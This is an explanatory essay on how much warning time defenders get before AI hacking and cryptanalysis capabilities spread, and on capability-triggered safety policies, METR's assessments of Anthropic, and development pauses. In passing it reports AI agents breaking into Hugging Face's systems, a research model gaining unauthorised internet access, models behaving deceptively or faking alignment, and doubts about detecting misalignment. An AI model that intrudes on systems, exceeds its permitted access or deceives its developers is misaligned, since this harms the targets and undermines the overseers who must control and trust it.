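### Models that nobody outside has seen

These measurements mostly start from the day a closed model becomes public, but as Raschka notes, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If Anthropic had a model as good as Fable 5.1 two months before releasing it, the capability would have taken about 124 days to become downloadable. Anthropic and anyone it told could have used all 124 days, while a hospital that first heard of the capability in September had 64.

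Private models therefore put the best closed systems further ahead of open-weight ones than the published figures suggest. This lengthens the warning period only for people who know about the private models. Private models can also eliminate the warning, because a government's hackers might steal or build one instead of waiting to download an open-weight model.

Developers can give defenders some of the extra time by letting them use a model early. Anthropic does this through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI through a similar project, Daybreak. The blogger jyn writes in *a year to fix security* that the two projects worked with companies, foundations, governments and charities to find and fix software flaws before openly available models could find them.

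Z.ai did something similar on a smaller scale. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that it held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks in August while it tested its safeguards, and gave selected security partners controlled access. The delay gave defenders about a fifth of the warning time they had already lost between the 2025 and 2026 measurements, when the midpoint of AISI's range fell from eight months to five and a half.

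### What defenders can do in four months

Mozilla's work on its Firefox browser shows what a well-prepared team can do with early access. Mozilla used one of Anthropic's public models to fix 22 security flaws in Firefox 148. It then used an early version of Mythos Preview to fix 271 in Firefox 150, according to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*. In April 2026, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in total, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. That is about 14 times the earlier monthly rate.

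Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits both the stronger models and the team's better methods of steering them and filtering their results, so the months of practice mattered too. Most of the hardening work reached users well before GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview on the test of working attacks.

Restricting access to Mythos Preview gave Mozilla extra time, which it used, but some commentators think that restricting access no longer gives anyone extra time. In 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* agreed with the warning and argued that freely available models had nearly caught up. A better objection to restricting access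 is that few organisations are like Mozilla.

Most software users have to wait for other companies to release fixes and then install them. Mozilla normally keeps the details of a flaw private for several months after fixing it, to protect people who are slow to update. For those people, a four-month warning period can end after a fix is available but before they install it. Papadatos, a critic of open-weight releases, made the same point about institutions in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. He said that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but hospitals can't adapt that quickly.

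Capabilities also keep advancing while defenders prepare, so by the time they are ready for one level, a higher one is already on its way to attackers. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of software tasks that the best closed models can complete more than doubles during a four-month buffer.

### Two days against a week

Defenders have less time when a software maker fixes a flaw. With open-source software, the fix may be public for days before users receive it, and an attacker can study it in the meantime. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested this for Epoch AI on six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Firefox sends out updates every week, and GLM-5.3 produced a working attack on every version in under two days. Its fastest attempt took 12 hours.

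Each success cost about $1,000 in computing, though the whole Firefox project, including setting up the tests, cost more than $100,000. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome browser failed after about $100,000 of computing, so the result doesn't apply to all software. Anthropic had already found that Mythos Preview could turn recent fixes into attacks. By October, people could do this without access to a restricted model.

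The table estimates the benefit of faster updates, assuming that fixes become public at random times, each update includes every fix made so far, and users install it immediately. It shows the share of fixes an attacker could exploit before the update arrives and the average time users would be exposed, across all fixes.

| Update schedule | Attack takes two days | Attack takes 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
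| Weekly | 71% of fixes, 1.8 days | 93% of fixes, 3 days |
| Daily | None | 50% of fixes, 3 hours |

Real users don't install every update immediately, so their exposure would be longer. Even so, daily updates would stop the slower attacker completely and cut exposure to the faster one by about 96%. Ament and colleagues also suggest keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, which could remove the gap. Software makers can adopt either practice during a buffer of several months, but after that they have only a day or two for each fix.

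An attacker with a far stronger model would gain little here, because most of the exposure comes from the update schedule. Cutting the attack time from 12 hours to zero would raise the average exposure under weekly updates from 3 days to 3.5.

### Whether stronger models can make up for lost time

If the best closed models are always several months ahead, defenders could also use them to find and fix flaws before attackers find those flaws with weaker open-weight models. Toner thinks this can work to some extent in some cases, as one part of using a buffer well.

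Mozilla is more optimistic. Attackers have traditionally had the advantage because they need only one flaw, while defenders have to worry about all of them. Finding a flaw that automated tools had missed could take an expert months. Mozilla says it has found no category of flaw that people can discover and Mythos Preview can't. If AI makes every flaw easy to find, defenders could fix them all, and Mozilla thinks they can finally win decisively.

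Whether that happens depends on how often different models find the same flaws. Suppose a program has 300 flaws, and defenders use a strong model to find and fix 95% of them, leaving 15. The attackers' weaker model can find half of the original 300. If the strong model also found all of those, the attackers get nothing. But if the weaker model has a 50% chance of finding each of the remaining 15, it will find seven or eight on average, and almost certainly at least one. In that case, defenders would have to fix about 99.5% of the flaws to have an even chance of leaving the attackers none.

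Evidence from Firefox suggests that the overlap is incomplete. Months after Mozilla's work with Mythos Preview, Epoch's experiments with GLM-5.3 found an unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October. In November, OpenAI said its GPT-6 Cyber model had found another 81 unknown flaws and suggested fixes, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). Some of these flaws may have been in new code, and stronger models would be expected to find more, but Firefox still had flaws after months of help from some of the best models available.

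The defenders' advantage in strength could grow even as their warning time shrinks. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that open-weight models lagged by fewer months than before, "but the months are denser now". Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated from METR's data that open-weight models were about 4.4 months behind closed models, which could therefore complete tasks 1.74 times as long. That ratio implies that the length of task models can complete doubles about every 5.5 months. If it doubled every 3.6 months, the same lag would mean a ratio of 2.3.

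For hacking, it is less clear whether the advantage has grown. Lyptus Research estimated from 291 tasks that AI's hacking ability had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024 and that open models were about 5.7 months behind, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*. The next table combines different doubling times with the midpoints of AISI's two ranges.

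| Assumption about hacking ability | Closed models' advantage in 2025, lag of 8 months | Advantage in 2026, lag of 5.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| Doubled every 5.7 months throughout | 2.6 times | 2.0 times |
| Sped up like METR's software tasks, from 7 months to 3.6 | 2.2 times | 2.9 times |

Defenders lost time whether hacking ability grew steadily or sped up, but their relative strength fell with steady growth and rose with faster growth. A larger advantage would help Mozilla search its code, but it wouldn't make a hospital install updates sooner.

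The advantage also belongs only to defenders who can use the best models. Open-weight models help some of those who can't. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. Papadatos calls this overstated. Delangue is right that a fix can spread as easily as an attack, but someone still has to install it.

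Evidence from the first months after GLM-5.3's release is inconclusive. In October 2026, disclosures of serious software flaws surged, straining the people who respond to cyberattacks. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) wrote that the surge marked the moment when AI's cyber risks started to become real, but he saw the strain on responders as a sign that the system was working. The number of published flaws can't show whether attackers or defenders are ahead, because it rises when either side finds more.

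A stronger model helps defenders most when finding flaws or writing fixes is the slow part of their work. When organisations have to replace their encryption, getting the fix to everyone may take five years. In that case, a model that cuts the time to find the flaw or write the fix from 40 days to four saves 36 days out of more than 1,800.

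## Cryptography: a case where preparation takes years

A bank and a customer's phone can agree on a secret key over a public network because some calculations are easy to do and very hard to undo. A computer can quickly multiply two large prime numbers, but it takes far longer to find the primes from their product. RSA, one of the internet's main codes, relies on this problem, often with a 617-digit product (RSA-2048). Elliptic-curve codes rely on a different calculation that is also hard to undo. Both also produce digital signatures, which let a phone check that an update comes from its maker.

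A large enough quantum computer would solve both problems quickly, using a method known since 1994. Nobody is known to have built one, but Vought (2026) told US federal agencies in *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* that one may exist in the coming decade. Nobody has proved that either problem is hard for ordinary computers, so a mathematician or an AI could also find a fast method for those machines at any time.

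A break would also expose old messages. *On the Practical Feasibility of Harvest-Now, Decrypt-Later Attacks* (2026) describes how intelligence agencies can copy encrypted traffic from fibre-optic cables without leaving a trace, then store it cheaply for decades while they wait for a way to decrypt it. The US National Security Agency (NSA) thinks adversaries are already doing this, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*.

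### Mosca's inequality

In *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers* (2015), the cryptographer Michele Mosca argued that systems protecting long-term secrets have to change especially early. His rule for how early uses three periods. Let x be the years the data must stay secret, y the years needed to change the systems, and z the years until someone can break the code. Some data will be exposed if

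x + y > z

Suppose messages must stay secret for 10 years (x), switching to the new code takes 7 years (y), and attackers will be able to break the old code 15 years from now (z). A message sent today is safe because it only has to stay secret until year 10. A message sent in year 7, just before the switch is complete, has to stay secret until year 17, but attackers can read it from year 15, so it is exposed for 10 + 7 − 15 = 2 years. Any message sent in the old code after year 5 is exposed for some time, and completing the switch two years sooner would prevent this.

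If y alone is greater than z, the old cryptography will still be in use when attackers can break it. They will then be able to read new messages as well as old ones, and forge signatures. If x alone is greater than z, anything an adversary has already recorded will become readable while it still needs to be secret. The strategic window for those messages has closed, because even changing systems immediately wouldn't protect them, although the attack may be years away.

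Strength appears in the inequality only as a yes-or-no condition, since z is the time until an attack can break the code. In September 2026 an Anthropic engineer used Claude to help break an 896-bit RSA challenge in about ten days on thousands of powerful chips, according to The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge*. By the usual estimate for the best published factoring method, RSA-2048 needs about 35 billion times as much work, or roughly a billion years on the same chips, so the result doesn't expose anything protected by RSA-2048.

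If the available computing power doubled every year, it would take 35 years to grow that much. A better method could close the gap suddenly, so nobody can predict z by extending a trend. Mosca allowed for this in his slides (CryptoExperts website, 2016), which define z as the time it will take for a large quantum computer to be built "or for any other relevant advance".

The condition also depends on cost. If breaking one key costs $10 million, a government might pay to read another country's diplomatic messages but not a stranger's bank statement. The most valuable secrets are therefore at risk earlier than others.

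*Cost of Delay for Post-Quantum Migration* (2026) criticises the rule for relying on a single estimate of z. *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* (Mosca and Piani, 2025) instead gives ranges based on a survey of 26 experts, putting the chance of a code-breaking quantum computer at 28% to 49% within ten years and 51% to 70% within 15. If x and y add up to ten years, the chance of exposure is therefore 28% to 49%.

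Many secrets have to be kept for longer than that. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) puts the secrecy period for national security information at 25 to more than 75 years, based on American declassification rules, and the time needed to change the systems at five to more than ten years. With those figures, z must be at least 30 years.

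### How long replacement takes

The replacements are *post-quantum* codes, which rely on mathematical problems that cryptographers think even a quantum computer can't solve. The US standards agency, NIST, spent ten years choosing the first of them. The main deadlines for adopting them come from the White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), Vought's memo, Mondaq's *Migrating from traditional algorithms to post-quantum cryptography*, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).

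| Systems | What has to change | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| US national security systems | New purchases | From 1 January 2027 |
| Most important US federal systems | Agreeing on secret keys | End of 2030 |
| Most important US federal systems | Digital signatures | End of 2031 |
| British organisations | Highest-priority changes | 1 January 2031 |
| Remaining government systems in the US, and all British organisations | Everything else | 2035 |

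It makes sense to replace key exchange methods before signature methods. Spies can record encrypted messages now and read them once they have a working attack, but they can't forge signatures until then.

*GAUGE* (2026) points out that any published deadline implies a view about when the attack will arrive. By Mosca and Piani's figures, a government that allows its last systems to change as late as 2035 accepts a 28% to 49% chance that a quantum computer capable of the attack will exist before then.

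The replacement of an earlier encryption standard suggests that these schedules aren't especially slow. The US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977. The search for a successor began in January 1997 and took four years, according to AFCEA, a military communications association. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a campaign group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in under three days. Yet in 2002 the government still allowed DES in older systems and planned to withdraw approval only in 2004, six years after that machine was built, according to a NIST bulletin.

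Some changes go faster. Cloudflare, which handles a large share of web traffic, began offering post-quantum encryption in 2022. *Prepping for post-quantum* (Patton and Schwabe, 2025) reported that by 2025 more than 35% of the human web traffic Cloudflare carried used this encryption. About 70% of British internet traffic now has this protection, according to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*. A few companies control the main browsers and much of the web's infrastructure, so they can protect billions of connections with software updates.

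The remaining systems will be harder. According to LBC's *UK public transport network 'at risk'*, Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, compared the job to fixing the Y2K date bug because people have to work on every piece of software that communicates over the internet. Some devices have the code that checks their updates built into the hardware. The NSA warned that buyers of such devices without post-quantum protection may have to replace them, according to The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026).

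### The announcements of December 2026

On 2 December 2026 the NSA urged the owners, operators and suppliers of US national security systems to speed up the move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. In a separate statement that day, the NSA and two other US government bodies said that recent advances in AI posed no immediate and widespread threat to current cryptography, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*. On 3 December Whitehouse confirmed that someone had made a new and "valid" discovery about algorithms now in use.

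Two days later, OpenAI and Anthropic issued a joint statement. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said these weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They had expected to finish changing their own systems several years from now, but moved the date to the first half of 2027, and sooner for critical systems.

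People outside the companies and governments therefore knew that the deadline had moved by years, but not how strong the attacks were. They could still act, because the same replacement cryptography works whether an attack takes a second or a month. A hospital, for example, can buy post-quantum equipment without knowing which old code has been broken.

The strength of the capability may still have influenced the decision. OpenAI and Anthropic knew what they had found, and presumably moved their dates because of it. Whitehouse also knew something about the discovery, but he called Britain's existing timetable sufficient and advised organisations to move faster if they could. The companies may have hurried because they can change their own software quickly and are attractive targets, but outsiders can't tell whether that explains the difference.

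The strength of an AI capability also affects how much it is worth paying to prepare quickly. If attackers could use a weakness next month, a bank should shut down vulnerable services and replace machines that still work, but if attackers need ten more years, the bank can save money by waiting until those machines wear out.

Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the NSA asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. The companies replied that slowing legitimate research wouldn't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. In Mosca's terms, z ends when the first adversary can break the code, whether or not anyone else knows. Secrecy might delay that date, but it can't help defenders learn when the date has passed.

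### Who is exposed at all

The inequality applies only if an attack on the code will eventually work, so who is at risk depends on which codes, if any, can be broken.

| If an attack breaks | Who is exposed | What they could use instead |
|---|---|---|
| Elliptic curves | Much web traffic, corporate networks and Bitcoin | Post-quantum standards |
| RSA-2048 | Many banks, websites and software makers | Post-quantum standards |
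| The main post-quantum standards | Systems that have already changed | A different kind of signature, but no equally ready way to agree on keys |

OpenAI and Anthropic haven't said whether the weaknesses they found affect RSA-2048. If the weaknesses don't affect it, someone who relies only on RSA-2048 is no more exposed to these attacks than before, but may still be exposed to a later quantum computer. Shaw argues in *Q-Day accelerated timeline across wider attack surface* that quantum computers will break widely used elliptic-curve keys much earlier than they break RSA-2048.

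The last row of the table matters most for the policy of changing quickly. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattices, the grids of points behind the two main post-quantum standards. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) describes a quantum method, found with an unreleased Claude model, that beats earlier ones on very large versions of the underlying problem but is far slower than existing attacks at the sizes people use. Anthropic still has confidence in both standards but said the result slightly lowered its long-term confidence in this type of lattice.

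MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reported that an independent panel of 21 cryptographers reviewed the work and recommended continuing the move to the new standards. The panel reasoned that delay would leave people using older codes that a much smaller quantum computer could break. This is a good argument for changing now, but it depends on how strong the lattice attack is. If the attack worked at ordinary sizes, people who had rushed to adopt the new standards might have to start again.

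Steven Murdoch, a computer scientist at University College London, told The Straits Times that lattice codes have no obvious replacement. That is too pessimistic for signatures, because NIST has already approved one method that doesn't use lattices. The worry is fairer for key agreement, where Vought's memo lists only possible future alternatives.

Organisations can use an old code and a new one together, so that an attacker has to break both. If each code had an independent 10% chance of failing while the data must stay secret, the chance of both failing would be 1%. The combination gives less protection against quantum computers, which would break the old code and leave only the new one. Vought calls it an intricate and resource-intensive stopgap.

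A longer-lasting remedy is to make codes easy to replace. In the worked example, cutting y from seven years to one would reduce x + y to 11 years, four less than z. Eurasia Review's *When AI Accelerates Mathematics, Can Global Digital Trust Keep Up?* suggests testing this by pretending to withdraw an algorithm and measuring how long organisations take to restore service.

### Where no replacement is ready

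*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) reported that Mythos Preview had helped researchers find an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a candidate for a future post-quantum signature standard. The timing was somewhat lucky, because no production system was affected. If researchers had found the attack after manufacturers had built HAWK into millions of devices, the attack would have been no stronger, but the repair could have taken years.

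The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), argued that this is the best time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world is still choosing new ones and researchers can discard the weak candidates. He made an exception for the possibility that AI undermines all the hard problems such codes rely on. In that case, AI's eventual strength would decide the outcome, because there would be no safe codes to switch to.

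The timing would also have been much worse if NIST had waited for proof of an attack. If the seven-year change in the worked example had to begin with ten years of developing a standard, y would be 17 and the exposure would grow from two years to 12. The old code would still be in use two years after it was broken. The short deadlines of 2026 are possible only because people began the slow work when nobody knew z.

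Few other dangers from AI have such a convenient remedy. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). No new standard can replace all flawed software, so defenders have to keep finding and fixing flaws. How well that works depends partly on whose model is stronger, as the recent warning periods for hacking showed.

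For an engineered disease or an AI that resists control, part of the defence may not exist yet, so nobody can reliably estimate y. A stronger threat may also make y longer. Masks and existing drugs might contain a mild new virus, while a worse one might require a vaccine that takes years to develop. In cryptography, by contrast, the replacement takes the same time to install however easily an attacker can break the old code. When a stronger threat needs a stronger defence, planners must also estimate how strong the threat will become to work out when to start.

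## Policies triggered by dates and policies triggered by capabilities

Planners who can't predict when a danger from AI will arrive, or how strong it will be, can avoid some of the difficulty by writing a rule that takes effect when a model reaches a stated level of capability.

In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024), Holden Karnofsky explains policies triggered by capabilities, which he helped develop in 2023. A developer commits to having safeguards Y in place if a model has capability X, and to delaying release or further development if those safeguards aren't ready.

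Karnofsky's main example is about chemical and biological weapons. The capability that triggers the rule, which he calls a tripwire, is the ability to give advice that would give a malicious person a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. This person has a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, but no deep expertise. A developer whose model can give such advice has to make sure that determined users can't get it and that terrorists are very unlikely to steal the model. If the developer can't do both, it shouldn't release or even keep the model.

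People with very different timelines can agree on this rule. Someone who expects the capability next year will expect the safeguards soon, and someone who thinks it will never arrive will expect the rule to require little more than testing. A law that required the same safeguards from 2028 would come too late if the capability arrived in 2027 and would waste years of effort if it arrived in 2040.

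### How companies set their thresholds

The table shows how three companies' frameworks worked as of September 2024, according to Karnofsky.

| Company | Threshold | What the company said it would do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A "high" or "critical" score in any of four risk categories | Not release a model that still scores "high" after safeguards, and stop developing one that still scores "critical" |
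| Anthropic | AI safety levels, loosely modelled on the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs | Tighten security and protection against misuse at each level, and pause if they aren't ready |
| Google DeepMind | "Critical capability levels" | Choose safeguards case by case, and pause or test more precisely if they aren't ready |

Each company needs a safety margin because nobody can test for the dangerous capability directly. Ideally, testers would give novices an AI model and see whether they could release a weapon. Developers instead set the model easier tasks, such as answering biology questions. A model that fails them is probably well short of the tripwire, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous. Karnofsky therefore suggests requiring the safeguards once tests show that the tripwire is fairly near.

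Two of the companies have since changed their approach. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's new policy relies on risk reports every three to six months, a changeable plan for future safety work, and approval of big advances by its leaders and oversight bodies. The policy also separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks every developer should have to do. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* introduced safety cases (evidence-based arguments that a system is safe) and a review before each model moves from research to staff use and then to release.

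These arrangements let a company respond to facts nobody foresaw when it set a threshold, but they also make it easier to carry on after crossing it. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, complained that Anthropic had abandoned its promise to slow down or stop, alone if necessary, when it couldn't give enough assurance about the risks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary flexibility in a reply reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

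The essay *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* describes if-then commitments that people might have made in 2020, such as pausing if an AI behaved deceptively or pretended to share its developers' goals. AI models have since done this, and no general pause followed. Developers could reasonably answer that a deceptive chatbot turned out to be less dangerous than people had feared, but they could give the same answer about any threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Such updates may be improvements, but a rule doesn't firmly bind a company that can rewrite it as its models approach the threshold.

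### A safety margin depends on a forecast

If a safeguard takes longer to build than the warning allows, work on it has to start before the warning comes. Karnofsky accepts this and expects companies to predict that they will have a model with the tripwire capability "in N years" and to hire enough people to be ready by then. The OpenAI framework he described called for tighter security if the company reached the "high" level or was "forecasted to reach" it.

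Suppose a safeguard takes P months to build and capability doubles every D months. Developers then have to start when

current capability / dangerous capability = 2^(−P/D)

The table uses METR's two doubling times to show how far below the dangerous level they need to start.

| Preparation time | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 74% | 56% |
| 12 months | 30% | 10% |
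| 24 months | 9% | 1% |

If a time horizon of a working month were dangerous, a developer that needed two years to prepare would have to start when its models could complete tasks of about an hour and 40 minutes, assuming the faster trend. Few people would see such a model as a warning. Setting a threshold that low would amount to forecasting that the trend will continue for two more years.

The same calculation shows why a fixed margin can become too small. A company that starts work when capability reaches 30% of the dangerous level has a year to prepare if capability doubles every seven months, but only about six months if it doubles every 3.6 months. To still have a year, the company has to notice the faster growth early enough to lower the threshold to 10%.

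Capability thresholds therefore suit safeguards that developers can put in place quickly, such as restricting who may use a model, much better than they suit treaties, new encryption or secure data centres. The rules themselves also take time to write. In September 2024, Karnofsky thought regulators might turn tested commitments into law in about two years at the earliest. He warned that if extremely dangerous capabilities arrived within a few years, the commitments might not be ready to contain them.

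### Has Anthropic crossed its threshold?

Even a clearly worded threshold can be hard to measure. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) summarises Anthropic's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" as two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect its models to be improving twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research. The speed-up must also be plausibly due to AI doing the research, rather than to more computing power or other resources.

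By that point, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic plans to have made its AI much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything in its own AI development. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which each AI helps build a better successor.) If Anthropic is late to recognize that it has crossed the threshold, these safeguards could be late too.

In February 2026, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff to judge whether AI could automate research, because its models had become too good for its tests to measure. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found this evidence inadequate but agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low. METR had a similar problem with its own tests, because only five of its 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can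 barely measure Claude Mythos*. This made its results unstable for the strongest models. METR has since introduced harder tasks.

In October, METR reviewed a different part of Anthropic's August report, on the danger that models with the wrong goals would cause a catastrophe. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk from its models in July was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's training or safeguards. They called the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

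This is a serious problem for capability thresholds. If the risk is low because a model's capabilities are limited, the company needs to know when they no longer are, and METR doubted that Anthropic's methods would show this.

METR investigated the pace of Anthropic's research in more depth from August to October. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on scores for unreleased models, other internal data and about 15 interviews. The next table gives its estimates as reported in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Each estimate compares recent progress with an earlier rate. A value of 2 would meet Anthropic's first condition if the earlier rate is the right baseline.

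| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from benchmark scores | 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Benchmark scores, using other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Benchmark scores, including other developers' models | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 wouldn't be surprising |

The right baseline is uncertain. METR's overall judgement compares recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. If AI was already helping a lot by 2025, the true baseline is slower and the speed-up is larger. The speed-up is smaller if Anthropic had an even faster period before then.

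The second condition is also hard to apply, because the result depends on how much of the doubling AI must cause. METR guessed that AI causes about 80% of the acceleration. If models are improving 1.9 times as fast, AI alone would make them improve about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Anthropic would be below its threshold if AI had to cause the entire doubling, but might be above it if AI only had to be the main cause.

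In August, Anthropic said its models hadn't reached the threshold by 15 July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed in November that those models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The same week, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, concluded from its findings that Anthropic had already met it.

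The possible crossing dates are therefore spread over nearly four months, enough time for METR's measure of capability to double. That is still much smaller than the error in many date forecasts. A threshold remains the better trigger for a safeguard that takes a week to put in place, but if the safeguard takes four months, the error could be as long as all the time a company had planned for it.

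Outsiders are in a worse position, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that publishing it could show competitors how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but withholding the evidence leaves the public unable to check whether Anthropic has crossed a threshold meant to protect them.

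### Delays and what they are for

If a safeguard won't be ready in time, developers can also delay the AI. How useful a delay is depends on what people do with the extra time. In 2026, companies and their employees made or proposed several delays for quite different purposes.

| Delay | Length | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's limited release of its Mythos-class models | February to June | To let selected partners fix software, and to strengthen safeguards against hacking |
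| OpenAI's pause | 20 September to 1 October | To contain its research models after one gained internet access |
| Amodei's proposed wait | 60 to 90 days each time | To put time between a much stronger model and its use in building the next |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter | None specified | To prepare the means of slowing AI development |

Amodei says Anthropic could have released its models to everyone in February. In his reply to Calvin, he estimated that holding them back had used up much of a several-month lead, but said the delay had let many companies secure their systems before models with similar hacking skills became widely available. Mozilla's repairs to Firefox support this, although the hospitals and small firms that most needed the extra time were least able to use it.

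OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because one had gained limited access to the internet, not because of a date or a capability threshold. Before resuming, it cut its most advanced training off from the live internet and built a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. This took only eleven days because OpenAI could make the changes itself. The pause gave governments and rival companies little extra time to prepare.

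*Pacing the Frontier*, which more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed in July, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. It did not ask for an immediate slowdown. An agreement to slow down will be fragile if countries can't check whether others are complying, and they may not have time to develop those checks once a crisis starts. People who disagree about when to slow down can therefore still support starting this work now.

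In September, Amodei went further and called on companies to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed.

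### A wait between generations of AI

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposed a law for the leading developers. The law would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

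This proposal combines a capability threshold with a fixed waiting period. Suppose a developer takes four months to build each much stronger model. With a 90-day wait, it would produce one about every seven months. If AI later cuts the building time to one month, the wait would reduce the pace from one model a month to one every four months. However fast research becomes, a developer that always waited 90 days could produce only about four such models a year.

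The real slowdown would probably be smaller, because staff could continue their research with the older model during the wait. A developer might also avoid the rule by improving its models in many small steps, none of which counts as "much stronger". Lawmakers could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that went through a full wait, but they would depend on the kind of measurement that METR found difficult.

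A wait of this length is long enough for about one serious investigation. METR's work at Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff 78 days and produced a range of 1.3 to 3. More evaluators might learn more in the same time. Bostrom's case for a brief pause once AGI exists depends on a similar hope, that researchers will learn most from the actual system.

Gyges (2026) doubts that METR could do this job, arguing in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. METR later publicly contradicted Anthropic about the threshold, so it is more independent than Gyges suggested. But Anthropic decided how much of METR's evidence people could see, and a government regulator shouldn't need a company's permission to disclose evidence.

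David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to protect themselves. The wait itself would mostly restrict the leading companies, since a small company far behind them has no model strong enough to trigger it. The objection applies more to compulsory assessments and tests if smaller developers must also undergo them, because large companies can afford them more easily. Another reason for suspicion is Calvin's claim that a draft bill Anthropic had shared with Congress would override important state laws and make it very hard for the federal government to block an AI system.

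Others will think 90 days is far too short. Cotra calculated that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. A few 90-day waits would add months to that schedule, which is plenty of time to test a model but little time to negotiate a treaty. Someone who thinks nobody yet knows how to make superintelligence safe would want developers to stop until somebody does, because a 90-day wait ends whether or not the problem has been solved.

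### Export controls as a bet on dates

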